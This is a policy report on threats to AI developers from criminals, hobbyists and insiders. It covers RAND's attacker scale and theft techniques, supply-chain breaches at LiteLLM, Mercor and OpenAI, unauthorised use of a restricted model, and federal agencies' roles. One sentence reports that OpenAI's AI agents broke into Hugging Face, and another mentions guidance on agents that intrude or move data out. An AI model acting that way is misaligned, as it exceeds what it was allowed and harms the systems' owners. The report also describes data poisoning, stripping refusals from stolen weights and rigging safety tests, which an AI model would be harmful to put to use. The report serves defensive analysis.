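# Protecting AI Technology from Non-State Attackers: Threats and US Federal Cybersecurity Measures

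## What needs protecting, and who are the non-state attackers?

Securing AI technology means protecting AI models, and the data, software, ideas and machines behind them, from theft, tampering and disruption. The concern here is attacks on AI developers, rather than the more familiar one of people using AI to attack others. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind keep much of what they build secret, partly to stay ahead of competitors and partly because frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time) can help with dangerous work such as hacking. Foreign intelligence services want those secrets, and so do non-state actors, meaning people or groups not acting for a government. These include criminal gangs, insiders, hobbyists, extremists and rival companies.

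State and non-state attackers call for different responses. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 20 experts from industry, government and research, concluded that AI labs face threats from states that no single company can handle alone. The experts rated a national strategy to deter such states as the most important priority. Several authors disclose that they work for or own security firms that would profit from the recommendations. Threatening to retaliate against a foreign government does nothing to stop a ransomware gang or an angry employee. A company can handle much of the defense against these attackers itself, and the police and courts can sometimes reach the culprit.

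### What there is to steal or damage

A company building a large language model, a program that learns from text how to write and answer questions, starts by collecting data. Often, much of it comes from public websites or commercial data sellers, as the American policy research organisation RAND notes in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), so the company never fully controls it. A thief gains little from raw web text that anyone could gather. The valuable parts are the filtering, the licensed material, the examples written by paid experts, and any private conversations users have shared. At this stage, tampering may matter more than theft. An attacker who plants material in the training data, a technique called data poisoning, can change how the finished model behaves without entering the company's network.

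The next stage is training, in which engineers write code that runs on thousands of specialised chips. The code is valuable to competitors, and criminals can search it for weaknesses or for passwords left in it by mistake. An attacker who can alter the code may do more damage than one who copies it. An intruder can also run their own programs on the chips at the company's expense, or hold up a costly training run and demand money.

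The research ideas behind the code also need protecting. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND sequel to the 2024 report, defines these insights as the techniques and know-how that materially improve AI systems. It cites an estimate that from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Some insights take tens of thousands of lines of code to implement, but others fit into a few sentences, and participants in the RAND workshop thought that some of the most important could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

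The value of a stolen idea depends on the thief's resources. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses people's ratings to make a model more helpful. Someone who stole it before publication would have had no model to run, but could have improved every model they trained afterwards. Training models requires chips, data and skilled engineers. A thief without them can still sell the idea to someone better equipped, or use it to fill one particular gap.

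Training produces the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model. RAND's 2024 report treats them as the most important asset because the expensive work has already gone into them. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that period cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A thief with the weights needs only enough computing power to run them and a description of the model's architecture (the structure the numbers fit into), which an expert might infer from the weights. The thief can then use the model without doing any research, or train it further, including to remove its refusals to help with dangerous requests. Frontier models already took up terabytes of storage in 2024, so a hobbyist would probably have to rent machines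 to run one.

The company then tests the model, which creates more material worth stealing. Testers may use a version with its safeguards switched off. They also record which tricks defeat those safeguards, and an attacker could use any that the company hasn't yet fixed to misuse the model. An attacker who alters the test questions or the grading code could make an unsafe model look safe. Meanwhile, the weights are copied to more machines that need guarding, usually with more people near them. RAND counts five settings in which a developer may have to protect the weights: training, research, internal use, the public service, and installations that another organisation runs on its own premises.

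Once a model is released to the public, the keys that give access to it also need protecting. A customer's key is a string of characters that lets their software use the model over the internet, and whoever steals it can use the model on the customer's account. An employee's credentials may give access to much more, including code, documents and perhaps the weights. Public release also makes the model harder to isolate, because the machines that serve customers have to be connected, directly or indirectly, to the outside. Rivals can also copy some of the model's abilities without stealing anything, by training their own model on its outputs, which is called distillation.

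A company can cancel a stolen key within minutes, evict an intruder from its chips and restore damaged code from a backup, but it has no comparable remedy for stolen weights. While a model runs only on the developer's machines, the developer can watch for misuse, ban a user, repair a safeguard or shut the model down. It can do none of this to a copy on someone else's computer, which works exactly as well as the original. A court can order a known thief to delete the copy, but once the file is on public download sites, nobody knows who has it. According to RAND's 2024 report, at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, had already leaked beyond recall. A stolen model loses some of its commercial value as newer models overtake it, but it keeps all its capabilities. Research ideas are just as hard to recall, though a competitor may discover the same idea independently, sometimes within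 weeks.

### The attackers and what they want

Hobbyists break in out of curiosity, for reputation, or because they think AI should be free to all. They have little money but don't always need it. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. In the 2026 study, experts judged several ways of stealing insights feasible even for the weakest attackers, including using exposed passwords, exploiting badly configured systems and tricking staff, all of which rely on defenders' mistakes. A hobbyist who posts a model's weights online for recognition does more lasting harm than a criminal who keeps them secret and demands a ransom.

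Criminal gangs want money. They can extort an AI company with ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) or sell its customer data, as they would with any other company. They can also make money in newer ways, by reselling access keys, threatening to publish model weights, or running a stolen model for fraud and hacking without anyone monitoring them. Gangs that can't break in themselves can buy stolen passwords or ready-made access to companies' networks.

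Insiders have few resources but a great deal of access. An employee may act out of greed, resentment or conviction, or to impress their next employer. Former employees are also a risk, because no security system can erase the ideas they remember. The experts RAND consulted for the 2024 report disagreed about many threats but generally agreed that insiders were a significant one. Among the ways research ideas could leak, participants in the 2026 study gave the highest priority to those that work through people (bribery, extortion, planted job candidates and loose talk). In many of these leaks, the employee means no harm.

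Extremists might steal a model to help with something such as planning an attack or making a weapon. A group that hates AI, or a particular company, might prefer to destroy things. Most such groups have little or no hacking skill. The exceptions are what RAND calls "well-resourced terrorist organizations", which it ranks alongside major criminal gangs.

Commercial rivals are probably the best placed to profit from stolen research ideas, because they already have the chips and engineers to use them. Stolen weights are less useful to them, because openly selling the weights as their own product would risk a lawsuit, but studying the weights can reveal how a competitor built them. Rivals' methods range from hiring a competitor's employees for what they know, which is legal within limits, to paying for a break-in.

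### RAND's scale of attackers

RAND sorts attacks into five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, to compare such different attackers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce the definitions in full. Each definition describes the most that an operation at that level can draw on.

| Level | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Other resources | Typical actors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
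| OC1 | One person with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None | Many hobbyists; untargeted attacks by better hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Professional hackers working alone; strong groups on low-priority targets |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million (insiders have much less) | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
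| OC4 | 100 people from varied professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state powers | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure built up over decades | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

Every kind of non-state attacker described above appears in the first three rows. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which uses the same scale to model cybercrime, divides attackers in much the same way. It puts a lone amateur criminal at OC1, a group of one to three people with about $10,000 at OC2, and a crime syndicate of about ten people with around $1 million at OC3.

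The important step is from OC3 to OC4, mainly because an OC4 operation can use the powers of a state. These include legal cover for its staff and interception of communications, which a gang can't buy on the open market. The budget also grows tenfold, but it does so from OC1 to OC2 as well. RAND's experts rated 38 ways of getting at model weights and found eight that were likely infeasible for anyone up to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. A company concerned only with non-state attackers can ignore those eight, which is why RAND pairs the scale with five levels of defence.

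Some non-state operations exceed the OC3 budget. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) sorts real terrorist and criminal operations by cost. It puts ransomware campaigns by Conti, a criminal gang, between $1 million and $10 million. The sarin programme of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, cost about $69 million in 2026 money. The comparison is rough because these figures may cover whole programmes, whereas RAND's budgets are for one operation. Aum was rich but had no state behind it, which suggests that a wealthy non-state group could exceed OC3 in funds and staff while still lacking much of what defines OC4.

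Insiders also fit the scale poorly. RAND puts them in OC3 because stopping them takes about as much investment as stopping a syndicate, but the necessary measures only partly overlap. A company could defend very well against outside hackers at this level and still have little protection against its own research staff.

The number of attackers matters as well as their strength. RAND's feasibility scores estimate the chance that a single operation succeeds, and RAND warns that the overall risk grows with repeated attempts. For illustration, if each attempt has a 1% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Hobbyists and petty criminals are far more numerous than intelligence agencies, so weak attackers don't necessarily pose a small risk. The definitions are also based on numbers of human professionals and dollars,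 and make no allowance for AI systems that do part of the work.

### Where the line blurs

Some criminals work for states part of the time. In 2017 the US Justice Department charged two officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, and two criminal hackers over a breach of at least 500 million Yahoo accounts. According to prosecutors, the officers directed and paid the hackers, and one of the hackers also searched accounts for credit card and gift card numbers to enrich himself. An investigator who saw only those searches would have taken them for ordinary crime.

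Companies can also fall between state and non-state attackers. In 2025 the Justice Department charged employees of i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor. Prosecutors said that the company sometimes broke into systems on the orders of Chinese security agencies, and sometimes did so on its own initiative and then tried to sell the agencies what it had taken. A commercial rival may also steal for its own benefit while its government knows and does nothing to stop it. A thief with no political ties can also sell to a state, so an OC5 actor can end up with what an OC2 actor stole.

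An operation's resources matter more to a company's defences than its sponsor does. A gang that borrows a state's tools is a stronger opponent than OC3, while ten freelancers who get only cash from a state may be no stronger than a syndicate. The sponsor still matters a good deal in law, because the US punishes trade secret theft more heavily when the thief intends to benefit a foreign government. Sanctions and other diplomatic tools also make more sense when a government ordered the theft. Investigators often can't tell who ordered a theft until long afterwards.

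### What counts as a federal measure

"Federal cybersecurity protocol" has no fixed legal meaning. People use the phrase for anything from an act of Congress to a web page of advice, so whether a company has to comply depends on which one is meant.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Whom it binds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statute | Congress | Everyone within its terms, with penalties for breach |
| Binding directive | An agency with legal authority, such as CISA | Mainly federal civilian agencies, in the case of CISA's directives |
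| Contract term | The agency that is buying | The supplier that signs |
| Technical standard | NIST or a private standards body | Nobody, until a law or contract requires it |
| Guidance | NIST, CISA, the NSA and others | Nobody |
| Voluntary agreement | An agency and a company together | The two parties, as far as its terms go |

An instrument can move from one row to another. For example, NIST's Special Publication 800-171, a catalogue of security requirements for sensitive government information on contractors' computers, doesn't bind private companies by itself, but defence contracts require suppliers that handle such information to follow it. RAND's 2024 report also lists the publication among the measures for stopping OC3 attackers. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies and doesn't by itself impose security duties on a private AI company.

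### The agencies and their new names

Five federal bodies come up repeatedly in this report. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, writes standards and guidance. It works slowly and in public. For example, it is taking comments until February 22, 2027 on a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from AI.

One centre within NIST deals directly with AI companies. NIST (2025) announced its conversion from the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The name has since changed again, to the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, though the older acronym still appears, including in a headline on the centre's official page. The centre helps to write security guidelines, makes voluntary agreements with developers, and leads unclassified tests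 of models for abilities that could threaten national security, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. None of its listed tasks gives it the power to order companies to do anything.

The National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign signals intelligence and helps protect the government's most sensitive systems and the defence industry. Schneier reported in *NSA AI Security Center* that the agency set up a centre for AI security after an internal study identified the theft and sabotage of AI models as a major national security challenge. The centre is now called the *Super Intelligence Security Center* (SISC). It works with industry, and its list of assets to protect is similar to the one above: training data, training software, models, their abilities and the process of developing them. However, its stated mission is AI in national security systems and the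 defence industry, so an AI company with no defence work is at the edge of its remit. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA also designates certain models for their advanced cyber capabilities.

The new names come from an executive order that President Trump signed on September 29, 2026, to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The order followed a summit with technology executives (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). The federal usage can mislead because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect far beyond human ability. The order covers official correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents, and it gives the new term the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion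 among federal agencies*, 2026). Security duties in statutes therefore mean what they meant before. By December 2026, several agencies were using both terms, sometimes on the same page.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and advises the private companies that run essential services. It can issue binding directives to civilian agencies, but it mostly offers AI companies warnings, advice and help after an attack. CISA often publishes jointly with the other agencies. On October 20, 2026, NSA (2026) announced guidance from SISC, CAISSI, CISA and other bodies on incidents during AI training and testing. Its ten practices concern AI agents that themselves break into systems or move data out without permission. The agencies "strongly encourage" organisations to adopt the practices, but the guidance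 is not binding.

Unlike the other four, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates computer intrusions and trade secret theft and makes arrests. Prosecutors in the Justice Department bring the charges. The FBI's powers are most effective against people within reach of American courts, such as an employee in California. They are much less effective against a gang in a country that won't extradite its members.

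## What have non-state attackers done to AI companies so far?

In March 2026 a criminal group tampered with LiteLLM, a free software package that many AI companies use. That led to a breach at Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Information from that breach reportedly helped a few unauthorized people gain access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. The evidence for the first two steps is good, but much of the account of the third comes from one anonymous source.

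### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM lets a program connect to more than 100 language models without separate code for each one. It is an attractive target because machines that run it tend to hold access keys for several AI services. It is also downloaded millions of times a day, according to an estimate by the security firm Snyk quoted in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026).

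The attackers got in through Trivy, a scanner that LiteLLM's developers used to check their code for security problems. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), blames three weaknesses. The scanner ran in the same environment as the rest of LiteLLM's release process. The passwords for publishing new versions of LiteLLM were stored there permanently, where any program in that environment could read them. LiteLLM also had not "pinned" Trivy, so its systems could fetch a new version of the scanner without anyone's approval. When someone compromised Trivy, LiteLLM ran the bad version, which apparently copied the publishing passwords.

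At 10:39 UTC on March 24, the attackers uploaded a malicious version of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public library of Python packages, followed soon afterwards by a second. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the hidden code searched each machine for database passwords, cloud account keys and other secrets. It then encrypted these and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. PyPI blocked both versions after about 40 minutes. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official packaged image were not affected, because that image specified exact versions of its components.

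*Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (Krebs, 2026) reports the security firm CloudSEK's finding that the forty-minute attack harvested secrets from more than 2,500 organisations. Australian investigators give a lower figure for TeamPCP's whole campaign, at more than 1,000 compromised organisations. They also estimate that it exposed over half a million credentials and stole at least 300 gigabytes of data, according to *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (Martin, 2026). The two counts of organisations may measure different things, since an organisation can lose a password that nobody then uses.

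The group behind the attack, TeamPCP, appeared in late 2025. It plants malware in a programming tool, steals credentials from programmers who install it, and uses those credentials to tamper with tools the programmers maintain. Austin Larsen, an analyst at Google, told Krebs that the group was "a peer community of individually-skilled actors" rather than a structured gang. In May 2026 it offered $1,000 in cryptocurrency to whoever could carry out the largest supply-chain attack with its published code, and promised to pay much more for useful access. In August, after an investigation with the FBI, Australian police charged two men aged 21 and 23 as alleged members. No court has tested the charges yet. TeamPCP probably belongs at OC3 on RAND's scale of attackers, the level of major criminal groups, though a loose network that recruits by competition is quite different from the team of ten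 professionals with a budget that RAND describes.

### The breach at Mercor

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to help produce training data for AI companies. It therefore holds many people's personal details, and possibly clues about what its customers are training their models to do.

The strongest evidence about the breach is Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a June 25 letter to experts whose data the intruder had taken. Mercor, which had finished its investigation by then, wrote that the malware in LiteLLM had let an intruder into some of its systems between March 24 and March 30, and that the intruder had downloaded data. (Mercor called LiteLLM a "code scanning tool", apparently confusing it with Trivy.) This settles how the intruder got in, at least by Mercor's own account, but Mercor did not name the intruder.

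Lapsus$, an older extortion gang that usually tricks people into giving up their logins, claimed responsibility. The gang reportedly put the data up for auction and claimed to have four terabytes. TechNadu's *Mercor AI Cyberattack Tied to LiteLLM Project Compromise, Lapsus$ Claims Breach* lists 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and about three terabytes of files, including video interviews and passports. Smalley's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* puts the gang's claim at only hundreds of gigabytes. The samples Lapsus$ published appeared to include internal messages and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. If genuine, the samples show that the gang had Mercor data, but not how much.

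Lapsus$ also claimed to have got in through Mercor's VPN, the private network that lets staff connect remotely. This could fit with Mercor's account, because the LiteLLM malware might have stolen a VPN credential. Researchers at the security firm Wiz believed that TeamPCP had recently begun working with Lapsus$ and other extortion groups. The most likely explanation is that TeamPCP stole the access and Lapsus$ used it to take the data, but neither Mercor nor the police have publicly confirmed this.

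The AI companies' main concern was whether the intruder had learned about their training projects. Nolan mentions unconfirmed reports that customers' datasets and details of their secret projects may have leaked. According to teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*, Mercor said the effect on customer data was limited because many customers work on their own platforms. It also said that "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had sensitive information affected. Mercor was defending several lawsuits and trying to keep its customers, so it had reason to play down the damage. Meta reviewed its security arrangements after the breach and stopped working with Mercor.

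### Strangers using Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, the date on its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for the model. It considered Mythos too good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses for a general release. Instead, it offered the model to eight large companies, including Apple and Microsoft, and about 40 other organisations to find and fix flaws in their own systems.

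Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few people in a private online forum had been using Mythos since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on an unnamed person familiar with the matter and documents it had seen. The group also supported its account with screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026).

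In this account, the group met on Discord, a chat service, and one member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group used that member's credentials to get into the contractor's environment. They then guessed the web address of Mythos from Anthropic's naming pattern for earlier models, which they had learned from the data stolen from Mercor. They used Mythos regularly for harmless tasks such as building websites, reportedly to avoid being noticed by Anthropic. The source also claimed that the group could reach other unreleased Anthropic models.

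An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed only that the company was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". The company said it had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. The rest comes from Bloomberg's reporting: the Discord group, the date of first access, the contractor's login, the help from the Mercor data and the absence of any hacking. A live demonstration is good evidence that the group could use the model, but much weaker evidence of how they found it or what else they used it for.

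*A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) still described the group as having access on April 23. Anthropic did not report a final outcome in its statements that week, and it is unclear whether the company later published its findings.

None of the reports suggests that the group took the weights, although headlines described a leaked model. They used Mythos on machines that Anthropic or its suppliers controlled, so Anthropic could cut them off once it knew which account to close. The episode is still worrying because it took little skill. One contractor's login apparently gave a group of hobbyists an insider's access at almost no expense. David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought a leak was bound to happen, since thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. Fortune had already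 learned that the model existed from details Anthropic left in a publicly accessible database.

### LiteLLM again

After March, LiteLLM rebuilt its release process with isolated environments and stronger checks, but in October 2026 an attacker published a malicious version by a different route. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) describes the steps in unusual detail.

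On May 27 someone at LiteLLM accidentally put a configuration file containing a master key into a public code repository. The key gave access to an experimental platform where AI agents wrote changes to LiteLLM's software. Staff soon noticed, removed the file and listed the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. On October 10 an attacker used the key to enter the platform and found a login token for GitHub, the service where LiteLLM keeps its code. The token belonged to the account that owned the whole organisation, and it let the attacker skip the usual second identity check.

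With the owner's powers, the attacker collected two engineers' tokens and searched other systems for more, mainly keys to AI models. They then tried to get a change to the release system approved in the normal way. When that failed, they used the owner's token to disable the restrictions. Publishing a release normally required approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. LiteLLM had relaxed this rule that week to speed up releases, letting any two engineers publish one together, and the attacker had two engineers' tokens. Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the rule anyway.

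The malicious version went out at about 11:40 UTC on October 21. LiteLLM noticed it shortly before 13:00 and had removed every copy from the public registries by 14:20. The code stole credentials and loaded tools for controlling the infected machine remotely (LiteLLM, 2026). Jensen and Wang call the attacker only "the threat actor", and it isn't clear whether TeamPCP was involved.

### Breaches at OpenAI

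TeamPCP also reached OpenAI through a supply chain attack on TanStack, a set of free tools for building web applications. On May 11, 2026, the group slipped 84 malicious files into 42 TanStack packages, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack*. In the same campaign, attackers compromised an official Python package from Mistral, a French AI company.

Two days later, OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) disclosed that the malware had infected two employees' devices. From there it entered some of OpenAI's internal code repositories and stole a limited number of credentials. The repositories also contained the certificates that prove an app comes from OpenAI, which a criminal could use to try to pass off a fake ChatGPT app as genuine. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had done so, but it replaced the certificates and told Mac users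 to update their apps by June 12. It also found no evidence that the attackers had reached user data, its intellectual property or the systems that run its products.

After an earlier incident involving another package, Axios, OpenAI had begun to introduce settings that can, for example, make a computer refuse any package published too recently. These settings would have blocked the malware, but the two infected devices didn't have them yet.

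In an earlier breach, which OpenAI announced in November 2025, an attacker broke into Mixpanel, a supplier that analysed how people used OpenAI's developer website. The attacker took the names, email addresses and approximate locations of some customers who used OpenAI's models through their own software. According to OpenAI, the stolen data did not include conversations, passwords or access keys. OpenAI did not name the attacker. It stopped using Mixpanel after the breach.

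The most revealing intrusion at OpenAI happened in early 2023, when a hacker entered the company's internal messaging systems and took details from a forum where employees discussed their latest work, the New York Times reported in July 2024. The hacker did not reach the systems on which OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff and the board in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. They did not treat the intrusion as a national security threat because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. Participants in RAND's workshop on algorithmic insights worried about losing this kind of information.

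### Insiders and leaked weights

The most serious prosecution so far is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material about the chips and software Google uses to train and run AI models. According to the indictment, he avoided immediate detection by pasting the material into a notes app on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading them to a personal account. During this period he was also involved with two technology companies in China, one of which he had founded. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Ding stood to profit personally, but the espionage counts require an intention to benefit a foreign government or its agents, so the case is hard to classify as either private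 or state theft.

A case involving two American companies is less clear. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li. It alleged that Li had copied confidential files about its Grok chatbot after accepting a job at OpenAI and selling about $7 million of xAI stock. These are allegations in a civil suit, and AI companies have a motive to bring such suits because they compete for staff. Outsiders also can't easily judge the allegations, because xAI has to keep the supposed secrets out of the public file.

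Model weights have also leaked, but by a different route. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download them. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the files had already spread too widely to contain. In January 2024 a model from Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. In both cases, the leak apparently came from people outside the developer who had received the weights legitimately or knew someone who had.

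The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), a scientific assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, stated that no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed by December 2025. That seems to conflict with the LLaMA leak, unless theft means breaking into a developer's systems or copying the weights from inside. LLaMA leaked from people Meta had shared it with, so better security at Meta would not have prevented the leak.

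The statement appears to hold a year later. The Mythos group used a model without taking it, the intruder at Mercor took data and code, and OpenAI reported losing credentials. Distillation campaigns copy a model's abilities but not its weights. In July 2026, OpenAI's own AI agents broke into Hugging Face, and the known accounts of that break-in don't describe a theft of a secret model's weights either.

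### How the attackers got in

Most of these attackers didn't have to defeat a frontier company's main defences, because they had a working credential or knew someone who did. In some cases, including those at Mercor and OpenAI, malware stole the credential. At LiteLLM in October, the credential was a key that staff had forgotten to cancel. The Mythos group had a contractor's login, and Ding had an employee's. This fits the view of RAND's experts that even the weakest attackers can exploit defenders' mistakes.

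Suppliers were the other common factor. LiteLLM and Mercor were young companies that few people would have considered critical AI infrastructure, yet most of the leading developers were customers of one or both. Even a lab that spends heavily on protecting its own network can depend on a start-up that leaves a password where a scanner can read it.

Criminals may not have tried very hard to steal model weights yet, so the absence of confirmed thefts doesn't show that the weights are safe. TeamPCP's malware collected any password it could find, from thousands of victims at once, and the attacker in October mostly wanted keys to AI services. Such keys are small and easy to sell, while weights are enormous and require expensive machines to use.

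### What victims may not have disclosed

Victims have often kept quiet. OpenAI didn't tell the public about the 2023 intrusion, which a newspaper revealed more than a year later. Anthropic's known statements about Mythos were replies to Bloomberg's story. Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected by the LiteLLM attack, yet SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which tracked TeamPCP's campaign, counted Mercor's acknowledgement eight days after the attack as the first by any organisation that the campaign had hit. Mercor's June letter went to people whose personal data the intruder had taken. State laws commonly require such letters for stolen personal data, but not for stolen code, research ideas or weights.

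A company may also not know that an attacker broke in or what they took. The October attacker had full control of LiteLLM's code repositories for 11 days, and LiteLLM discovered this only after the attacker published something malicious. An intruder who had copied the code and left might never have been noticed. A company's report of "no evidence" of further theft is more reliable if its systems recorded more activity and it kept the records longer, but outsiders rarely know these details.

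The publicly known cases are a skewed sample. Extortion gangs advertise their attacks, and tend to exaggerate them, because publicity helps them get paid. Employees who take files to a new job, and rivals who pay for a break-in, have good reason to keep quiet. Outsiders learned of the LLaMA and Mistral leaks because copies appeared on public websites. If a thief stole a model's weights for private use, the developer might be the only one able to notice, and it would have strong commercial reasons not to announce the theft.

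## How could criminals or insiders steal a model's weights?

A thief has to get into the machines that hold a model's weights and then move a very large file out before anyone stops the transfer. RAND's 2024 report deals mainly with getting in. It estimates that a criminal gang attacking an ordinary technology company would have at least a 40% chance of success with half of the techniques the report lists. Research published in January 2026 suggests that a thief could shrink the file considerably before moving it out, a step that has looked like the harder one because of the file's size.

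### Nine kinds of attack

RAND lists 38 techniques for stealing model weights, grouped into nine categories. It included a technique if it found a real case, if most of the experts who commented thought the technique likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that never became public. The list leaves out attacks other than theft, such as data poisoning. Real operations usually combine several techniques.

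Four of the categories are ordinary hacking. An attacker can run unauthorised code on a company's machines by exploiting a flaw in a program. RAND notes that the breach of LastPass, a password manager, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer, although a fix had been available for more than two years. Attackers can also use existing credentials after guessing them, finding them unsecured or tricking staff into revealing them. Uber's 2022 breach started with a message that fooled one person. It is harder to undermine the access control system so that it accepts false credentials. In 2011 an attacker did this by breaking into DigiNotar, a company that vouched for the identity of websites, and issuing fake certificates that exposed the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of Iranians. Finally, an attacker can bypass the main security system by finding something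 it doesn't cover, such as a forgotten backup. In 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data through an access token with overly broad permissions.

Attacks specific to AI exploit the software used to build and run models, or the model itself. For example, attackers used flaws in Ray, a framework popular with leading AI companies, to reach sensitive data and mine cryptocurrency on other people's chips. RAND also counts distillation as an AI-specific attack.

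"Nontrivial access to data or networks" covers eavesdropping, picking up signals that computers give off, and reaching networks with no internet connection. The security firm ESET found 17 families of malware that had crossed into such networks on USB devices over 15 years, and suspected that states were behind all of them. Unauthorised physical access can be much cruder. Attackers posing as night cleaners at a Japanese bank's London office installed devices that recorded keystrokes, hoping to steal hundreds of millions of pounds.

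In a supply-chain attack, the attacker gets in through a supplier, as Mercor's intruder did. In an older case, attackers got into the retailer Target through its heating and air-conditioning contractor and stole the financial details of 110 million customers. The last category, human intelligence, means getting access through people, by bribing them, threatening them or planting job candidates. RAND points out that recruiters can lie about who they are and what they want. For instance, an employee who thinks AI companies are too secretive might help someone who claims to be campaigning for openness.

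### What RAND thinks criminals could do

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. It asked them to rate how feasible each technique was for each level of attacker, showed them the provisional scores, and held workshops to discuss the scores. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the techniques. The final scores are rounded summaries of opinion rather than averages, and RAND discarded any claim that a technique was infeasible for a group already known to have used it.

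Scores run in steps of 20 percentage points, from 1 (up to a 20% chance of success) to 5 (more than 80%). The table gives the highest score in each category for each level of non-state attacker, from amateurs (OC1) to crime syndicates and insiders (OC3).

| Category | Number of techniques | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
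| Undermining access control | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Supply-chain attacks | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Human intelligence | 5 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Amateurs score as high as 3 on only three techniques: exploiting software that the victim hasn't updated, tricking staff, and using exposed credentials. A lone professional (OC2) is better at the first two and has a fair chance of expanding limited access.

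An OC3 attacker scores 3 or more on 19 of the 38 techniques. The two highest scores are for tricking staff and for expanding access after getting in. The 11 techniques that score 4 include bribery, extortion, supply-chain attacks and exploiting "zero-days", flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. OC3 attackers score higher than OC2 attackers partly because they have more money. According to RAND, a zero-day costs between $10,000 and $2.5 million. Even the cheapest would use up an OC2 attacker's whole budget, while a syndicate with $1 million could buy several of the cheaper ones.

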